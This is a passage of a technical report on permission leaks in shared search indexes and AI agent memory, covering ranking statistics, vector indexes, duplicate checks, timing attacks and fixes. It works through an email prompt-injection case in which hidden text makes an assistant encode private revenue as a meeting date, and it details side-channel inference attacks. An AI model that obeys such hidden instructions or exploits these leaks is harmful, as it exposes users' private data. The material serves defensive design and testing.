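Here q is the embedding of the query and d is the embedding of the note. Unlike BM25, the formula doesn't use N, df or average length, so adding notes to Bob's memory doesn't change the similarity between Alice's query and her Apollo note. If the system checks permissions first and then compares the query with each of Alice's notes, she gets the same notes in the same order with the same scores, whatever Bob stores. Both results require a fixed embedding model, because retraining it on stored notes would let Bob's text affect every embedding.

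An exact search over everyone's notes also produces the right scores, but if it keeps only a limited list of candidates, Bob's notes can still crowd out Alice's before the filter runs.

Exact search, which compares a query with every embedding, slows as the number of notes grows, but this matters little for most personal memories. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) found that exact search is faster than an approximate index when the group of embeddings is small. Most RedNote users have ten memories or fewer.

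### How hidden notes change a graph

An approximate index saves time by examining only part of the collection. A widely used kind, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), is a layered graph with one node for each embedding and links between nearby nodes. A search starts in the top layer, which has few nodes and long links, and moves to neighbours closer to the query. On the bottom layer, which contains every embedding, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and explores their neighbours. Han and colleagues say this list is usually five to ten times as long as the number of results requested. The search returns the closest notes it has found, which may not be the closest in the index.

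Every new note changes the graph. *MESS* (2026), which describes a private search system based on HNSW, explains that the index links a new node to a limited number of nearby ones, in both directions. If a neighbour already has its maximum number of links, it must drop one. A link to Bob's note can therefore replace a link between two of Alice's notes.

To illustrate the effect, suppose notes lie on a line instead of in hundreds of dimensions, and each links only to its two nearest neighbours. Alice stores notes at 0, 10 and 18, and then Bob adds two notes. Alice searches for the two notes nearest to 18. The search starts from her note at 0, and a filter removes Bob's notes after the search finishes.

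| Positions of Bob's hidden notes | Links from Alice's note at 0 | Alice's results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 18 | 18, then 10 |
| 30 and 31 | 10 and 18 | 18, then 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 only |

In the last row, both links from the starting note lead to Bob's notes. Those notes link only to each other and back to the start, so the search never reaches Alice's other two notes. She can infer that someone has written about the subject of her note at 0.

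In real graphs, a hidden note will only occasionally make one of Alice's disappear, and she would find it hard to control which one. This is because notes have more links, with 16 per note in some of Han and colleagues' measurements, and the upper layers provide routes between distant parts of the graph.

According to *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), the graph's layout also depends on the order in which notes arrive and on random choices during construction. Alice therefore couldn't tell from one missing note whether Bob or chance was responsible. But invariance requires the probability of each result to stay the same with or without Bob's notes, and a graph that includes them can't guarantee this.

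Bob's notes affect which of Alice's notes appear in the results, but if the index keeps full embeddings, the notes that appear still have the correct similarity scores.

### Clusters and compression

Other approximate indexes group embeddings into clusters and search only the clusters nearest to the query. DigitalOcean's *How to Create a Vector Index* explains that IVFFlat, one such index, chooses its cluster centres from the data present at build time. In a shared index, that data includes hidden notes.

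Suppose the index has two clusters and searches only the one nearer to the query. Alice has notes at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and asks for the two nearest to 4.9. If she is alone in the index, the cluster centres are at 1.5 and 8.5, so she gets the notes at 2 and 1. If Bob has 50 notes at 20, they form one cluster and all of hers form the other, so she gets the notes at 2 and 8. Bob's notes have changed her second result even though they are far from her query. The centres stay in place until someone rebuilds the index, so they can still reflect notes that Bob has deleted.

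In the data used in *Curator* (2024), a paper on indexes for many tenants, most tenants could read less than 5% of the embeddings, but the structure of a shared index followed the distribution of the whole collection. The paper treats this mismatch as a performance problem.

Compression can also change the scores. To save memory, an index may replace each number in an embedding with a short code. One method finds the smallest and largest values in the collection and divides the range between them into 256 steps. If one of Bob's notes doubles the range, each step becomes twice as wide, and two of Alice's notes that had different codes may end up with the same one. Product quantization, another common method, learns its codes from a sample of stored embeddings, so one user's notes can also affect how another's are encoded.

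Comparing the best candidates again using their full embeddings restores their scores but can't recover a note that the compressed search left out. Cutting every embedding to its first 256 numbers avoids the problem, because each shortened embedding doesn't depend on anyone else's data.

### Filtering after or during the search

The filter can add a larger and more predictable effect. pgvector, an extension that adds embedding search to PostgreSQL, applies filters after it scans an approximate index. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's documentation, a filter that matches 10% of rows leaves an average of only four results from pgvector's default list of 40 candidates.

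The actual number depends on whose notes lie near the query. If Bob's take 38 of the 40 places, Alice gets two results.

pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains that, since version 0.8.0, pgvector can keep scanning until it has enough results or reaches a set limit. This makes missing results rarer, but the search has to scan more when hidden notes surround the query, so the delay may reveal them instead. Operators can also choose a relaxed mode that sometimes returns results slightly out of order, and hidden notes might affect that order by changing how far each round of scanning gets.

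The same release changed how PostgreSQL decides whether to use an approximate index. PostgreSQL's *pgvector 0.8.0 released* recommends avoiding an approximate index when an ordinary one is equally fast, because a search with the ordinary index finds every true match. But PostgreSQL bases the decision on statistics about the whole table, so Bob's notes could affect which method it uses for Alice.

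Elastic's *Vector search filtering* presents pre-filtering as the alternative. In a graph index, this often means that the search can return only permitted notes, but the index still links everyone's notes together. The search's route depends on hidden notes if it may pass through them. If it must avoid them, some of Alice's notes may become unreachable because the only path to them ran through Bob's.

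ACORN, a filter-aware index that Han and colleagues discuss, gives each note more links so that the permitted notes stay connected. The extra links make lost results less likely but don't remove Bob's influence on the graph. AIM, the Microsoft framework that checks permissions inside its vector index, would have the same weakness if it used a graph of everyone's memories.

A separate graph for each tenant solves this part of the problem. Qdrant's *Configure Multitenancy* advises most operators to keep all tenants in one collection, where the database indexes their embeddings together by default. Operators can instead switch off the shared graph and have Qdrant build one for each tenant. Qdrant recommends this mainly to speed up indexing, but it also keeps Bob's notes out of Alice's graph. The setting doesn't cover keyword search, where Qdrant warns that tenants still share BM25 statistics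 unless a query restricts those statistics to one tenant.

### Lost recall and inferred content

Research on filtered vector search mostly measures speed and recall. *DARTH* (2025) defines recall as the fraction of the true nearest neighbours that a search finds. Low recall harms users even if nobody is spying. Han and colleagues give the example of a doctor who misses a relevant clinical record and chooses the wrong treatment.

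To keep recall high in a mixed index, they lengthen the candidate list by a factor λ:

λ = notes in the index / notes in the index that the user may read, rounded up

With Alice's four notes and Bob's 20, λ is 24/4, or 6, so the search keeps six times as many candidates. In their measurements, search time rose almost in proportion to the number of candidates kept. A system that follows this rule would therefore take longer to answer Alice as Bob stored more notes, until it was scanning the whole index. She could use the delay to estimate how much other people have stored, but not what they wrote.

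Han and colleagues' design saves time by first searching indexes that contain only permitted notes. It then searches a mixed index more thoroughly only if that index seems to contain something closer to the query. If the closer item can be a hidden note, the extra work would reveal that someone has written about the query's subject.

Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, directly measured how well attackers could infer whether an index contained a particular document when their accounts could all search that index. The attackers became more successful as they pooled results from more accounts, even though the system added noise to the similarity scores. The pattern also held on a large HNSW index. If each account can search only its own tenant's index, Burnat's model gives zero leakage about other tenants.

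Because of how the indexes work, Alice could in principle work out the content of Bob's notes from a filtered approximate search, but these studies don't demonstrate this. A graph or a set of clusters probably affects the results too irregularly for a simple attack. The number of results left after filtering is a more practical signal.

### The operator as adversary

Some work on private vector search protects users from the company that runs the machines rather than from other users. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping agent memory inside trusted execution environments, hardware that encrypts data even while a processor is using it. The company can't read the stored data but may still see which parts of memory or disk a search touches. Two searches that touch the same parts are probably about the same subject.

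MemTrust disguises these patterns by visiting decoy nodes in the graph and fetching dummy groups of embeddings alongside the real ones. Fetching one dummy group for each real one doubles the computing work per search and halves the number of queries the system can answer in a given time. Zhou and colleagues describe the protection as best-effort, and the timing of disk reads can still reveal how much data is in active use.

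The decoys don't protect Bob from Alice. If the system ranks everyone's notes together, his notes affect her results just as they would outside the protected hardware, and she can see those results. A system could also prevent Bob's notes from affecting Alice's results at all and still let its operator read every note.

### A note that saves but can't be found

Engram also uses embeddings to avoid storing duplicates. When a user saves a note, Engram looks up the most similar notes in the index and discards the new one if any similarity reaches 0.92. Deng found that this check compared the new note with every user's notes, including private ones.

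Suppose Bob has a private note that reads "Northwind has accepted our offer". Alice suspects a deal and tests her guess:

1. She asks her agent to remember "Northwind accepted the offer".

2. Engram finds Bob's note among the five nearest neighbours, with a similarity of, say, 0.97. It discards Alice's note but returns an identifier, as if it had saved the note.

3. Alice searches for her sentence and finds nothing. If nobody had a similar note, her own would have appeared.

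She doesn't need to see scores or compare rankings. Deng points out two other signs, which require access to logs or monitoring. The audit log records a skipped duplicate, and the event log grows while the number of searchable notes stays the same.

The test shows only that a similar note exists, and that note may have a different meaning. Two embeddings can be about 23 degrees apart and still have a similarity of 0.92, so "Northwind has rejected our offer" might also count as a duplicate. Alice could narrow down what Bob wrote by trying several wordings and seeing which ones Engram discards. She would have to delete each note that Engram kept before trying the next one, or Engram might discard the new wording as a duplicate of her own note. Deng didn't measure how much of a hidden note someone could recover this way.

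None of the fixes to search would help, because Alice's note never becomes searchable. Even an exact search over her own notes would not find it. Invariance of search doesn't cover discarded notes, though Goguen and Meseguer's broader definition does.

The error also loses data. If Bob deletes his note later, neither of them has a copy.

### The fix and simultaneous writes

Deng's fix checks whether the writer may read each neighbour before comparing similarities, which excludes Bob's private note from the comparison. It also raises the number of neighbours from 5 to 32 when the permission filter is active.

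Three tests cover the basic behaviour. One user must be able to save and find a note that matches another user's private note. Engram must still discard a duplicate of the user's own note. With access control off, it must still remove duplicates across users, as a single-user system should.

Simultaneous writes needed separate tests. Two running copies of Engram can use the same store, but each has its own lock, so neither waits for the other to finish checking for duplicates. In one test, Deng simulated the index returning a neighbour whose record isn't available yet. Engram ignores such a neighbour and saves the new note, which is the safe choice because Engram can't identify the neighbour's owner without the record.

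Another test has two users save the same text ten times each, all at once. Each user must end up with one to five copies. The upper limit confirms that Engram still removes some duplicates, but the test would pass even if the number of Alice's copies depended on what Bob was doing. In a smaller test, each user saves the text five times, and one of them must then be able to find it. That test failed when Deng disabled the permission filter, so it can detect the original leak.

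### Why 32 neighbours may not be enough

Interference is still possible under the new limit because Engram selects the neighbours from everyone's notes before checking permissions. Suppose Alice has an old note about Friday's office closure. She then saves the company's official announcement, which has a similarity of 0.96 to that note. Some of her colleagues have already saved the announcement privately, word for word.

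With 31 such copies, Alice's old note takes the last of the 32 places, so Engram detects the near-duplicate and discards her new note. With 32 copies, the old note is no longer among the 32 results. The filter removes all the neighbours, Engram finds no duplicate, and Alice ends up with both notes. She can then infer that at least 32 hidden notes are closer to the announcement than her old note is.

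The fix makes this situation more likely in one respect, because it lets every colleague keep a copy of the announcement. The old version would usually have kept only the first copy. With an approximate index, fewer hidden copies could be enough to make the search miss Alice's old note, if those copies changed the graph around it.

If the limit were still five neighbours, five copies would be enough. Raising it to 32 makes accidental crowding less common and deliberate crowding more work. To prevent both, Engram would have to search for duplicates only among notes Alice is allowed to read.

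### When one user's notes suppress another's

A later clean-up step called mechanical merge had a similar flaw. It searches all active notes for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 and suppresses the note in each pair with the lower salience, a score for importance. Before the fix, it did not check who owned the two notes.

If Bob had a similar note with higher salience, Alice's note could disappear from her results after she had saved it successfully. She could then infer that a near-duplicate existed, and the clean-up report, which counts suppressed notes, might give her further evidence. She could also remove Bob's notes from use, without permission to read or change them, by writing similar notes with higher salience.

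Deng's fix skips pairs with different owners and fetches 20 neighbours instead of 5. Three of the five tests failed on the old code. Two checked that neither user's note could suppress the other's, whichever had the higher salience. The third checked that a system memory, which has no owner, could not suppress a user's note. The other two tests confirmed that Engram still merges duplicates from the same user and system memories with each other. Deng also tested merging and the duplicate check together, in case the combination leaked, and those tests passed on the first run.

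Deng accepts that a user with 20 or more near-duplicates may have to wait for a later clean-up to merge the rest. But as described, the fix fetches 20 neighbours before it skips other users' notes, so those notes can fill the list too. Later clean-ups wouldn't help Alice then, because they never remove her colleagues' notes, which would take the same places each time. In the office example, the 32 copies that got her second note past the duplicate check would also prevent the clean-up from merging it.

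Deng rejected comparing all of a user's notes with one another because the work grows with the square of the number of notes. That is a lot of work for someone with 100,000 notes, but ten notes require only 45 comparisons.

### Private facts that became readable to everyone

The most serious storage error directly exposed facts from one user's conversations to all other users. Engram uses a language model to extract short facts from conversations and stores each one as a new memory. The extraction step didn't record whose conversation a fact came from, so the owner field stayed empty. Engram treats memories without an owner as system memories, which everyone may read.

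In an example adapted from Deng, Bob tells his agent, "I am meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge." Engram keeps the conversation private but extracts the fact that Bob is meeting Mallory at the Whitebridge. Alice searches for "Mallory" and receives that fact without having to infer anything. The extracted version may be easier to find than the original conversation.

Pre-filtering wouldn't have stopped this leak, and a test of search invariance wouldn't have detected it, because both rely on the label, which wrongly allowed Alice to read the fact. To catch it, a test would have to follow Bob's private conversation through extraction and check whether anything derived from it reached Alice.

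The fix is a single line that copies the conversation's owner to the fact. Deng tested it with conversations from each of two users, system conversations, and a batch that mixed both users' conversations. Deng found the error before any outside user was exposed to it.

Engram also multiplies each fact's search score by the language model's confidence in the extraction. Deng checked this step and found no leak, because each score uses only that fact's own confidence value. Alice's ranking and scores stayed the same whether the confidence values for Bob's facts were all 1, all 0, or varied.

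One kind of derived memory, the schema, still has no owner by design. A schema is a general pattern that Engram infers from stored memories and shares with all users. This sharing is safe only if the schema contains no private details from those memories.

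## The order of operations that closes the leaks, and the alternatives

Almost every leak in Engram occurred because some step of the search or storage code processed Bob's notes before the system checked whether Alice could read them. Deng's fixes moved the check earlier, but several still left it until after the system had filled a list of limited length. The system can prevent all of these leaks by passing only documents the user may read to every step that counts, compares, expands or cuts off documents.

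### The correct sequence

The rule follows from the definition of invariance. Suppose two stores differ only in Bob's private notes, which Alice can't read. If each step of her search uses only her query, the notes she may read, and the output of earlier steps, then the first step produces the same output for both stores, so the second does too, and so on to the last. Steps may make random choices, provided that hidden notes don't affect the odds.

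A single step that reads Bob's notes breaks this chain, and a filter at the end can't repair it.

A search that follows the rule looks like this:

```
search(user, query, k):
    readable = the documents this user may read now
    index    = the part of the index that holds only readable
    stats    = N, df and avgdl, counted over readable
    first    = first_pass(index, query, stats)
    query2   = expand(query, first)
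    keyword  = keyword_search(index, query2, stats)
    nearest  = embedding_search(index, query2)
    pool     = fuse(keyword, nearest)
    ranked   = rerank(pool, query)
    results  = the first k of ranked
    if the user may no longer read one of results: start again
    return results
```

If a step runs on everyone's notes instead, its leak returns:

| Step that runs too early | What Bob's notes can then do |
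|---|---|
| Index search | Take places on the candidate lists, or change the route through a graph of embeddings |
| Word counts | Change how much each search word counts |
| First pass and expansion | Add a name from his notes to Alice's query |
| Second search | Push her notes off the new lists, even if the expanded query is clean |
| Fusion | Leave gaps in the ranks, or stretch the range of scores |
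| Reranking | Change the boosts, or what a language model compares her notes with |
| Cut-off | Leave her with fewer than k results |

The final check is a safeguard and should never find anything to remove. If it does, either an earlier step is faulty or someone withdrew a permission during the search. Returning nine notes instead of ten would reveal to Alice that a tenth exists, so the system should repeat the search with the current permissions and alert the operator.

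The second step is the hardest to get right in practice. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the permission filter during the vector search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. But pgvector filters after scanning when it uses an approximate index, so an operator has to check how the database runs the particular search as well as whether it accepts a filter.

A system may build its graph links, cluster centres, compression codes or synonym lists from everyone's notes long before anyone searches. Changing the order of steps within a search can't undo that, so the restriction has to apply when the system builds these structures. The same is true of training an embedding model or reranker on stored notes. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, proposes a strict rule that a user may have access to a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document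 used to train it.

The system should apply permissions when it saves a note as well as when it searches. The duplicate check and the later clean-up should look for neighbours only among notes that the writer may read, and any fact extracted from a conversation should inherit the conversation's permissions.

### Shared notes, auditors, caches and changing permissions

Giving each company its own part of the index protects it from other companies, but it doesn't protect Bob from Alice, because they work for the same company. Their system needs finer divisions, which it can make by grouping documents that have the same set of readers. Alice's private notes form one group, the notes she shares with her team form another, and the notes open to the whole company form a third. Her search then covers only the groups she may read.

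The word counts for such a search are easy to compute because they can be added across groups of notes. If Alice has four private notes, one of which mentions Apollo, and the company has 96 open notes, ten of which do, then N is 100 and df is 11. Total length adds up the same way. The engine can store these counts for each group in advance and add them when Alice searches, without counting any of Bob's private notes.

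This becomes impractical if nearly every document has its own list of readers. Bhatt and colleagues, who had to group documents for training, say that in enterprise systems many documents commonly share the same few sets of readers. This is probably even more true of agent memories, since most are either private to one person or open to a team.

An auditor who is allowed to read everything can get results based on everything. Her rankings will differ from Alice's, which is consistent with invariance. But private data can still leak if the agent itself has an auditor's rights. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. If the memory service receives only the agent's credentials, the first step of the sequence returns everyone's notes, and all the later steps use them.

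Caches can reopen a leak that the search itself has closed. If a cache stores results under the text of the query alone, Alice may receive the list computed for Bob. Filtering that list before she sees it would hide the text of his private notes, but the order of the remaining results would still depend on them. The cache therefore has to store each entry under both the query and the set of documents the user could read at the time. The same applies to cached word counts, expanded queries and candidate lists.

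Even a correctly labelled cache can reveal one user's activity to another through timing. If each new note clears the whole cache, Alice's next search will be slower whenever Bob has saved something. Clearing only the entries for groups that contain the new note avoids this.

The conversation also acts as a cache, because a note that enters the prompt usually stays there for later turns. Arceo and Narsing point out that many agents keep this context without rechecking permissions. Their design, which they built into the open-source agent framework OGX, checks permissions on every turn.

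When Bob withdraws a note from the team, the system has to update the counts and the permission together. If the counts lag behind, Alice's ranking temporarily depends on a note she can no longer read. Neither of the two access-control papers solves this. Arceo and Narsing assume that a document's owner never changes after the system stores it, and Bhatt and colleagues leave permission changes to future work.

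### Why the right order doesn't settle timing

The order of operations specified in a query determines what a search returns, but not how long it takes. A database can run the steps in any order that returns the right rows, and it usually uses the order it estimates will be fastest.

Espiritu and Cash explain why PostgreSQL limits this freedom for tables with permission rules. A user's condition can cause a visible error on a hidden row, for example by dividing by a value that is zero in that row. PostgreSQL therefore applies the permission rule first, unless the condition uses only operators it classes as leakproof, meaning they have no such visible side effects. Equality and comparison operators qualify, although they still allow the delay that reveals a matching hidden row.

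To find out how much an attacker could learn from the delay, Espiritu and Cash built a hospital database with a million patients and 10,000 clinics, each with one doctor. The attacker was a doctor who could see only the patients of one clinic. Earlier work had used timing to test single values, but Espiritu and Cash used ranges:

1. The attacker asks for patients whose social security number lies in a certain range and times the reply.

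2. If the reply is fast, no patient has a number in that range, and the attacker drops it.

3. If it is slow, the attacker splits the range in half and tests both halves.

4. After about 30 splits, the range contains a single number out of a billion possibilities.

The attack recovered 99.99% of the million numbers in about 150 minutes, using 40 million queries. Testing every possible number in turn would have taken an estimated 70 hours. A second experiment combined conditions on several columns to link values belonging to the same patient. For a sample of 100,000 patients, this reconstructed every record of social security number, postcode and age in 1.3 hours.

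A busy server made the test less reliable, but repeating each query four times restored its accuracy to over 99.9%, even at 95% processor load. The signal was weaker with a simpler permission rule. The original rule looked up the doctor's clinic in a second table for every matching row, which was slow enough to measure. When the rule instead read the clinic from the doctor's session, a single timing was right only 73% of the time on an otherwise idle server, and using eight timings raised that to 96%.

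Espiritu and Cash first rebuilt the index to sort entries by clinic, then by social security number. This order groups each clinic's entries together, so a search can read them without touching any other clinic's. But PostgreSQL couldn't use it, because the permission rule was wrapped in a function that the query planner couldn't inspect. They rewrote the rule as an ordinary subquery so the planner could limit the search to one clinic.

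With both changes, the timing test was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and repeating it eight times didn't help. With either change alone, it was still right 100% of the time. An operator who adds a tenant column to the front of every index but leaves the rule as it was may have gained nothing. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, which prints the plan for a query, shows whether the search starts from the tenant.

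The fix works only for rules that can come first in an index, such as "same clinic" or "same owner". Rules that depend on complicated conditions for each row may not work this way. Tables with many searchable columns need many such indexes, and staff who are allowed to search all clinics get slower results because matching values are no longer next to each other in the index.

Other defences against timing attacks are slower or less reliable. A system can make every query take as long as the slowest one, or add random delays, which an attacker can partly average out. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison proposed running the permission check on a dummy row when nothing matches. This works only for columns where no value occurs twice, and it slows down every search that finds nothing.

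An agent memory index should be organised by reader first and by word or embedding second. Memory services often let a caller filter by date or type, and those filters may run on the kind of database column that Espiritu and Cash attacked. Text search may be harder to attack. In preliminary tests, Espiritu and Cash couldn't measure a similar delay in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch as reliably as in PostgreSQL. No index layout removes every delay, since Alice's searches may also slow down when Bob keeps the same machine busy.

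### How the alternatives compare

Operators who can't rebuild their search around the correct sequence have several partial options:

| Approach | What it closes | Main cost | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | All leaks between the separated users, except delays from shared machines | Disk space and files for many small indexes | Reliable word weights in small collections |
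| A separate view of a shared keyword index for each user | Leaks in keyword search, except timing | Permission data in every part of the index | The same |
| Word counts from an outside public collection | Word-count leak | A stored table of counts | Accurate weights for in-house vocabulary |
| Word counts from public documents in the index | Word-count leak | A public or private mark on every index entry | Weights that reflect private notes |
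| Autocomplete limited to visible words | Letter-by-letter leak, if the word counts are also safe | A permission check in each search | Nothing they were allowed to see |
| Hidden scores | Attacks that need scores | Very little | Applications that use the scores |
| Noise | Nothing completely | Tuning and a limit on queries | Accuracy |

**Separate indexes** are the simplest to reason about, because Bob's notes are never in the index that Alice searches. RedNote avoided the overhead of millions of tiny collections by building its own storage engine. Wang and colleagues report that some Elasticsearch operators have also made separate indexes work through careful tuning.

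**Query integration**, which Büttcher and Clarke proposed in 2005, keeps one index but gives each user a separate view of it. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a security manager sits between the index and the part of the engine that processes queries. If 51 notes contain "apollo" and only one is Alice's, the security manager passes on that one, and the engine computes a df of 1. Her scores are the same as if she had her own index.

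The time it takes to build this view can still depend on Bob's data. If the security manager reads all 51 entries to find Alice's one, her search may slow down as Bob adds notes. Later designs compute parts of each view in advance to speed up searches. Wang and colleagues doubt that the approach suits large cloud services, because every shard would have to store permission data.

### Word counts from public documents

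Wang and colleagues looked for a defence that needed fewer resources. They noticed that earlier defences were designed to reproduce the exact scores of a separate index, although users would probably accept slightly different scores. Neither of their two proposals uses private documents for word counts.

The first, public-corpus DFs, takes the counts from a public collection, such as GitHub's public code or a set of published emails. A word that doesn't occur there gets a df of 1. Bob can then write "apollo" as often as he likes without changing its weight.

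In their tests, this slowed searches by about 1%. The table of counts for the whole English Wikipedia, with 3.6 million documents and 14.5 million different words, would take about 250 megabytes, which fits in a server's memory.

To measure the effect on results, they used 530,000 documents from NIST, the US standards agency, and 150 queries for which people had already judged which documents were relevant. They ranked the documents once with the collection's own word counts and once with counts from the Enron emails. With BM25, the share of relevant documents among the first five fell from 44% to 43%. The shares among the first 20 and first 100 stayed at 31% and 17%.

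The small loss is encouraging because the emails came from one company and had no particular connection to the documents. But this was only one test on English text, and Wang and colleagues caution that the search was not very accurate to begin with. A more accurate search engine might lose more. They also didn't test computer code, where a name that is rare in ordinary English may appear in every file.

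The second proposal, blind DFs, counts only the public documents already in the index. The engine marks each entry as public or private and adds to a word's count only when someone stores a public document containing that word. This method needs no outside collection, but the marks take up more space as the index grows. Wang and colleagues describe the method but do not test it. They note that changing a document from public to private could be hard to handle.

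In agent memory, "public" has to mean readable by everyone whose ranking uses the counts. Notes open to all employees qualify if only employees search the index. If a contractor who can't read those notes also searches the index, the counts will leak information about them to the contractor.

Both methods fix only part of the pipeline. BM25 also uses N and the average document length, so these have to come from public documents too. And if the permission filter still runs last, Bob's notes can still take places on the candidate lists and leave gaps in the ranks.

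### Autocomplete and hidden scores

Public word counts also don't stop the letter-by-letter attack on autocomplete. Even if the weight of each expanded word comes from Wikipedia, an attacker can still tell from the sum of the weights that a hidden note contains a word starting with the letters typed so far.

Espiritu and Cash propose expanding a prefix only to words that occur in documents the user may read. They expect the check to be quick because the engine needs to do it only once per search, but they don't report a test. The engine has to do the check before it limits the list to 50 words. Otherwise, 50 of Bob's product codes beginning with "ap" could fill the list before it reaches "apollo", and Alice's own Apollo note would no longer match.

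They also suggest leaving the word weights out of autocomplete scores. This would change the order of results only in applications that combine several such searches, which Espiritu and Cash had not seen anyone do.

Hiding scores from users takes even less work, but it leaves the attacks that use only the order of results.

Elastic suggested two stronger defences to the services Wang and colleagues had tested. One is to switch off ranking where users can do without it, for example by listing matches from newest to oldest. The other is to keep sensitive words in fields that don't affect the ranking, but this requires software that can reliably recognise them, which is difficult for a codename like Apollo that looks like any other name.

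### Noise and colluding accounts

Adding random noise to the scores makes any single comparison less reliable. Wang and colleagues mention an early scheme of this kind and say it is unclear what protection it gives. Differential privacy provides a way to state the protection precisely. It compares two indexes, D and D′, that differ in one document, and requires for every set of possible outcomes S:

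Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S] + δ

Here ε limits how much one document can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the document as without it. Invariance is stricter because it requires ε and δ to be zero for any change to the hidden documents.

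Burnat examined what happens if a service gives this guarantee to each account separately but one person controls k accounts. The attacker sends the same query n times from each account and averages all kn replies. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √(kn) compared with a single reply, but leaves the effect of the hidden document unchanged. The ratio of effect to noise is therefore √k times what it would be with one account.

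If each account has a guarantee of ε = 1, the combined ε is about 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for 50. At 7.07, a result could be more than a thousand times as likely with the document as without it. To keep the combined ε at 1 against 50 accounts, the service would have to give each account an ε of about 0.14, which takes roughly seven times as much noise.

The engine also has to add noise to every score before it picks the top ten. If it picks the ten by their true scores and then adds noise, the choice of documents has already leaked.

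Even without collusion, the noise can be large enough to put search results in nearly random order. Burnat's main experiment allows each account 10,000 queries. For an ε of 1, the paper's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 3,600, although similarity scores run only from −1 to 1. With 100 queries per account, the standard deviation is still about 320.

The attack experiments fit the theory but also show that an ordinary user may see little. In the simplest test, each account had an ε of 4, and the attacker had to distinguish noisy scores from an index with a certain document from those from an index without it. The attacker was right 53% of the time with one account and 64% of the time with 20, compared with 50% for guessing. On an index of a million passages, the list of results that users receive revealed almost nothing. The increase in leakage with more accounts appeared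 clearly there only in internal scores that Burnat recorded for comparison.

The result applies only to accounts that search the same index, as Alice's and Bob's do.

Differential privacy also protects one document at a time. Bob has 20 notes about Apollo, and the ε for all of them together can be up to 20 times as large. Bhatt and colleagues raise this objection to using differential privacy in companies, where a secret usually appears in many related records. They consider it unworkable to protect all those records because it would take too much noise.

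### Whether to accept some leakage

Some operators may reasonably accept some leakage. Separate indexes can cost too much in a large deployment, and an index that puts the tenant first slows down staff searches across the whole organisation.

Word statistics from small collections are also unreliable. In Alice's four notes, "apollo" and "meeting" might each occur once, so both get a weight of 1.20, although "meeting" is a much less useful search word. Counting words across everyone's notes would correct this.

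The practical risk may also be low, because the most damaging attack on search engines depended on favourable conditions that someone typing questions to an agent is unlikely to have.

These arguments are weaker for agent memory than for search engines. Most people have only a few dozen notes, so searching them exactly and counting the words in them takes little compute. An operator who worries about poor statistics can take word counts from public documents, which barely reduced search quality in Wang and colleagues' test. Deng's 81% on LongMemEval is also reassuring, because each question came with its own history of only about 500 messages.

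Claims that such leaks pose little risk have also been wrong before. Espiritu and Cash recovered whole records through leaks that vendors had largely dismissed. Crowded candidate lists also cause searches to miss results, even without an attack.

Bhatt and colleagues make the most general case for strict enforcement. They argue that a defence that works only with some probability gives an attacker a chance to succeed, and that companies need rules they can verify and audit. Their main example is an email assistant:

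1. Bob sends Alice an email that asks to meet. Hidden text in it tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest that day of the month.

2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. It searches her files and finds that the revenue is $7 million.

3. The draft suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it.

A filter that looks for financial data would find none in the reply, and a filter for malicious instructions might miss the hidden text. Bhatt and colleagues instead require the assistant to use only documents that everyone involved may read. Since Bob can't read the revenue report, the assistant must leave it out or ask Alice for explicit consent. In the sequence above, the readable documents would then be those that both Alice and Bob may read.

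This rule makes the agent somewhat less useful, because a reply to someone outside the company could draw on very little, even if Alice would have been happy to share more. The rule also depends on correct permissions, so it would have let through the private facts that Engram had stored without an owner.

The principle covers "any content used in training, retrieval, or generation", which would include Bob's notes if the engine uses them to count words or fill a list. But the check that Bhatt and colleagues propose for searches applies only to documents about to enter the prompt. Engram's original search would have passed it, because the four notes that reached the prompt were all Alice's. Bhatt and colleagues' argument against probabilistic defences also applies to side-channels, but enforcing the principle there means moving the check to the start of the search.

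An operator who can't fix everything at once should start by filtering before query expansion and before the candidate lists are built. Either step can reveal hidden content in a single search, and filtering first also makes the results more reliable. The word counts can be fixed next, by computing them from public documents if necessary. Timing leaks can be fixed last if people reach the system only through an agent, but not if they can query the database directly.

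## How to test a memory system for these leaks

An operator who moves the permission check to the start of the search still has to confirm that no later step depends on notes the user isn't allowed to see. Most published tests of isolation between users can't confirm this, because they count the documents or facts that reach the wrong person. If Bob's notes only change the order of Alice's results, that count is zero. To find the leak, a tester has to repeat Alice's search with different notes in Bob's memory and compare her results.

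### What isolation tests measure

Arceo and Narsing use a typical measure, the share of cross-tenant queries that return at least one unauthorised passage. They gave three synthetic tenants 100 documents each and sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's material. Permission checks cut the share from nearly all queries to none. The checks also kept other tenants' text out of the results for all 90 queries that tried to trick the system into ignoring its rules.

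Another of their experiments shows that the leakage rate can miss other tenants' data displacing a user's results. On a database that filters after the search, they increased the collection from 100 passages to 50,000. The leakage rate stayed at 0%, but the share of correct passages that reached the user's top five results fell from 100% to 0.2%, because other tenants' passages filled the candidate list before the filter removed them.

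*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a test that MemClaw's developers ran on their live memory service. They set up 24 agents in four groups within one tenant. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for the group and one for itself, and every agent then tried to get every secret. In 164 of the 192 attempts, the agent had no right to the secret. When the developers fetched the memories directly by identifier, the service returned the secret in all 164.

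That figure alone doesn't prove a breach, because the developers used a key that gives access to the whole tenant. But there was a breach in a separate test with a key limited to one agent, where the agent could read another group's memory without the required trust level. After a fix on May 31, 2026, all 36 repeat attempts failed. Searches, as opposed to direct fetches, returned the secret in 72 of the 164 unauthorised attempts.

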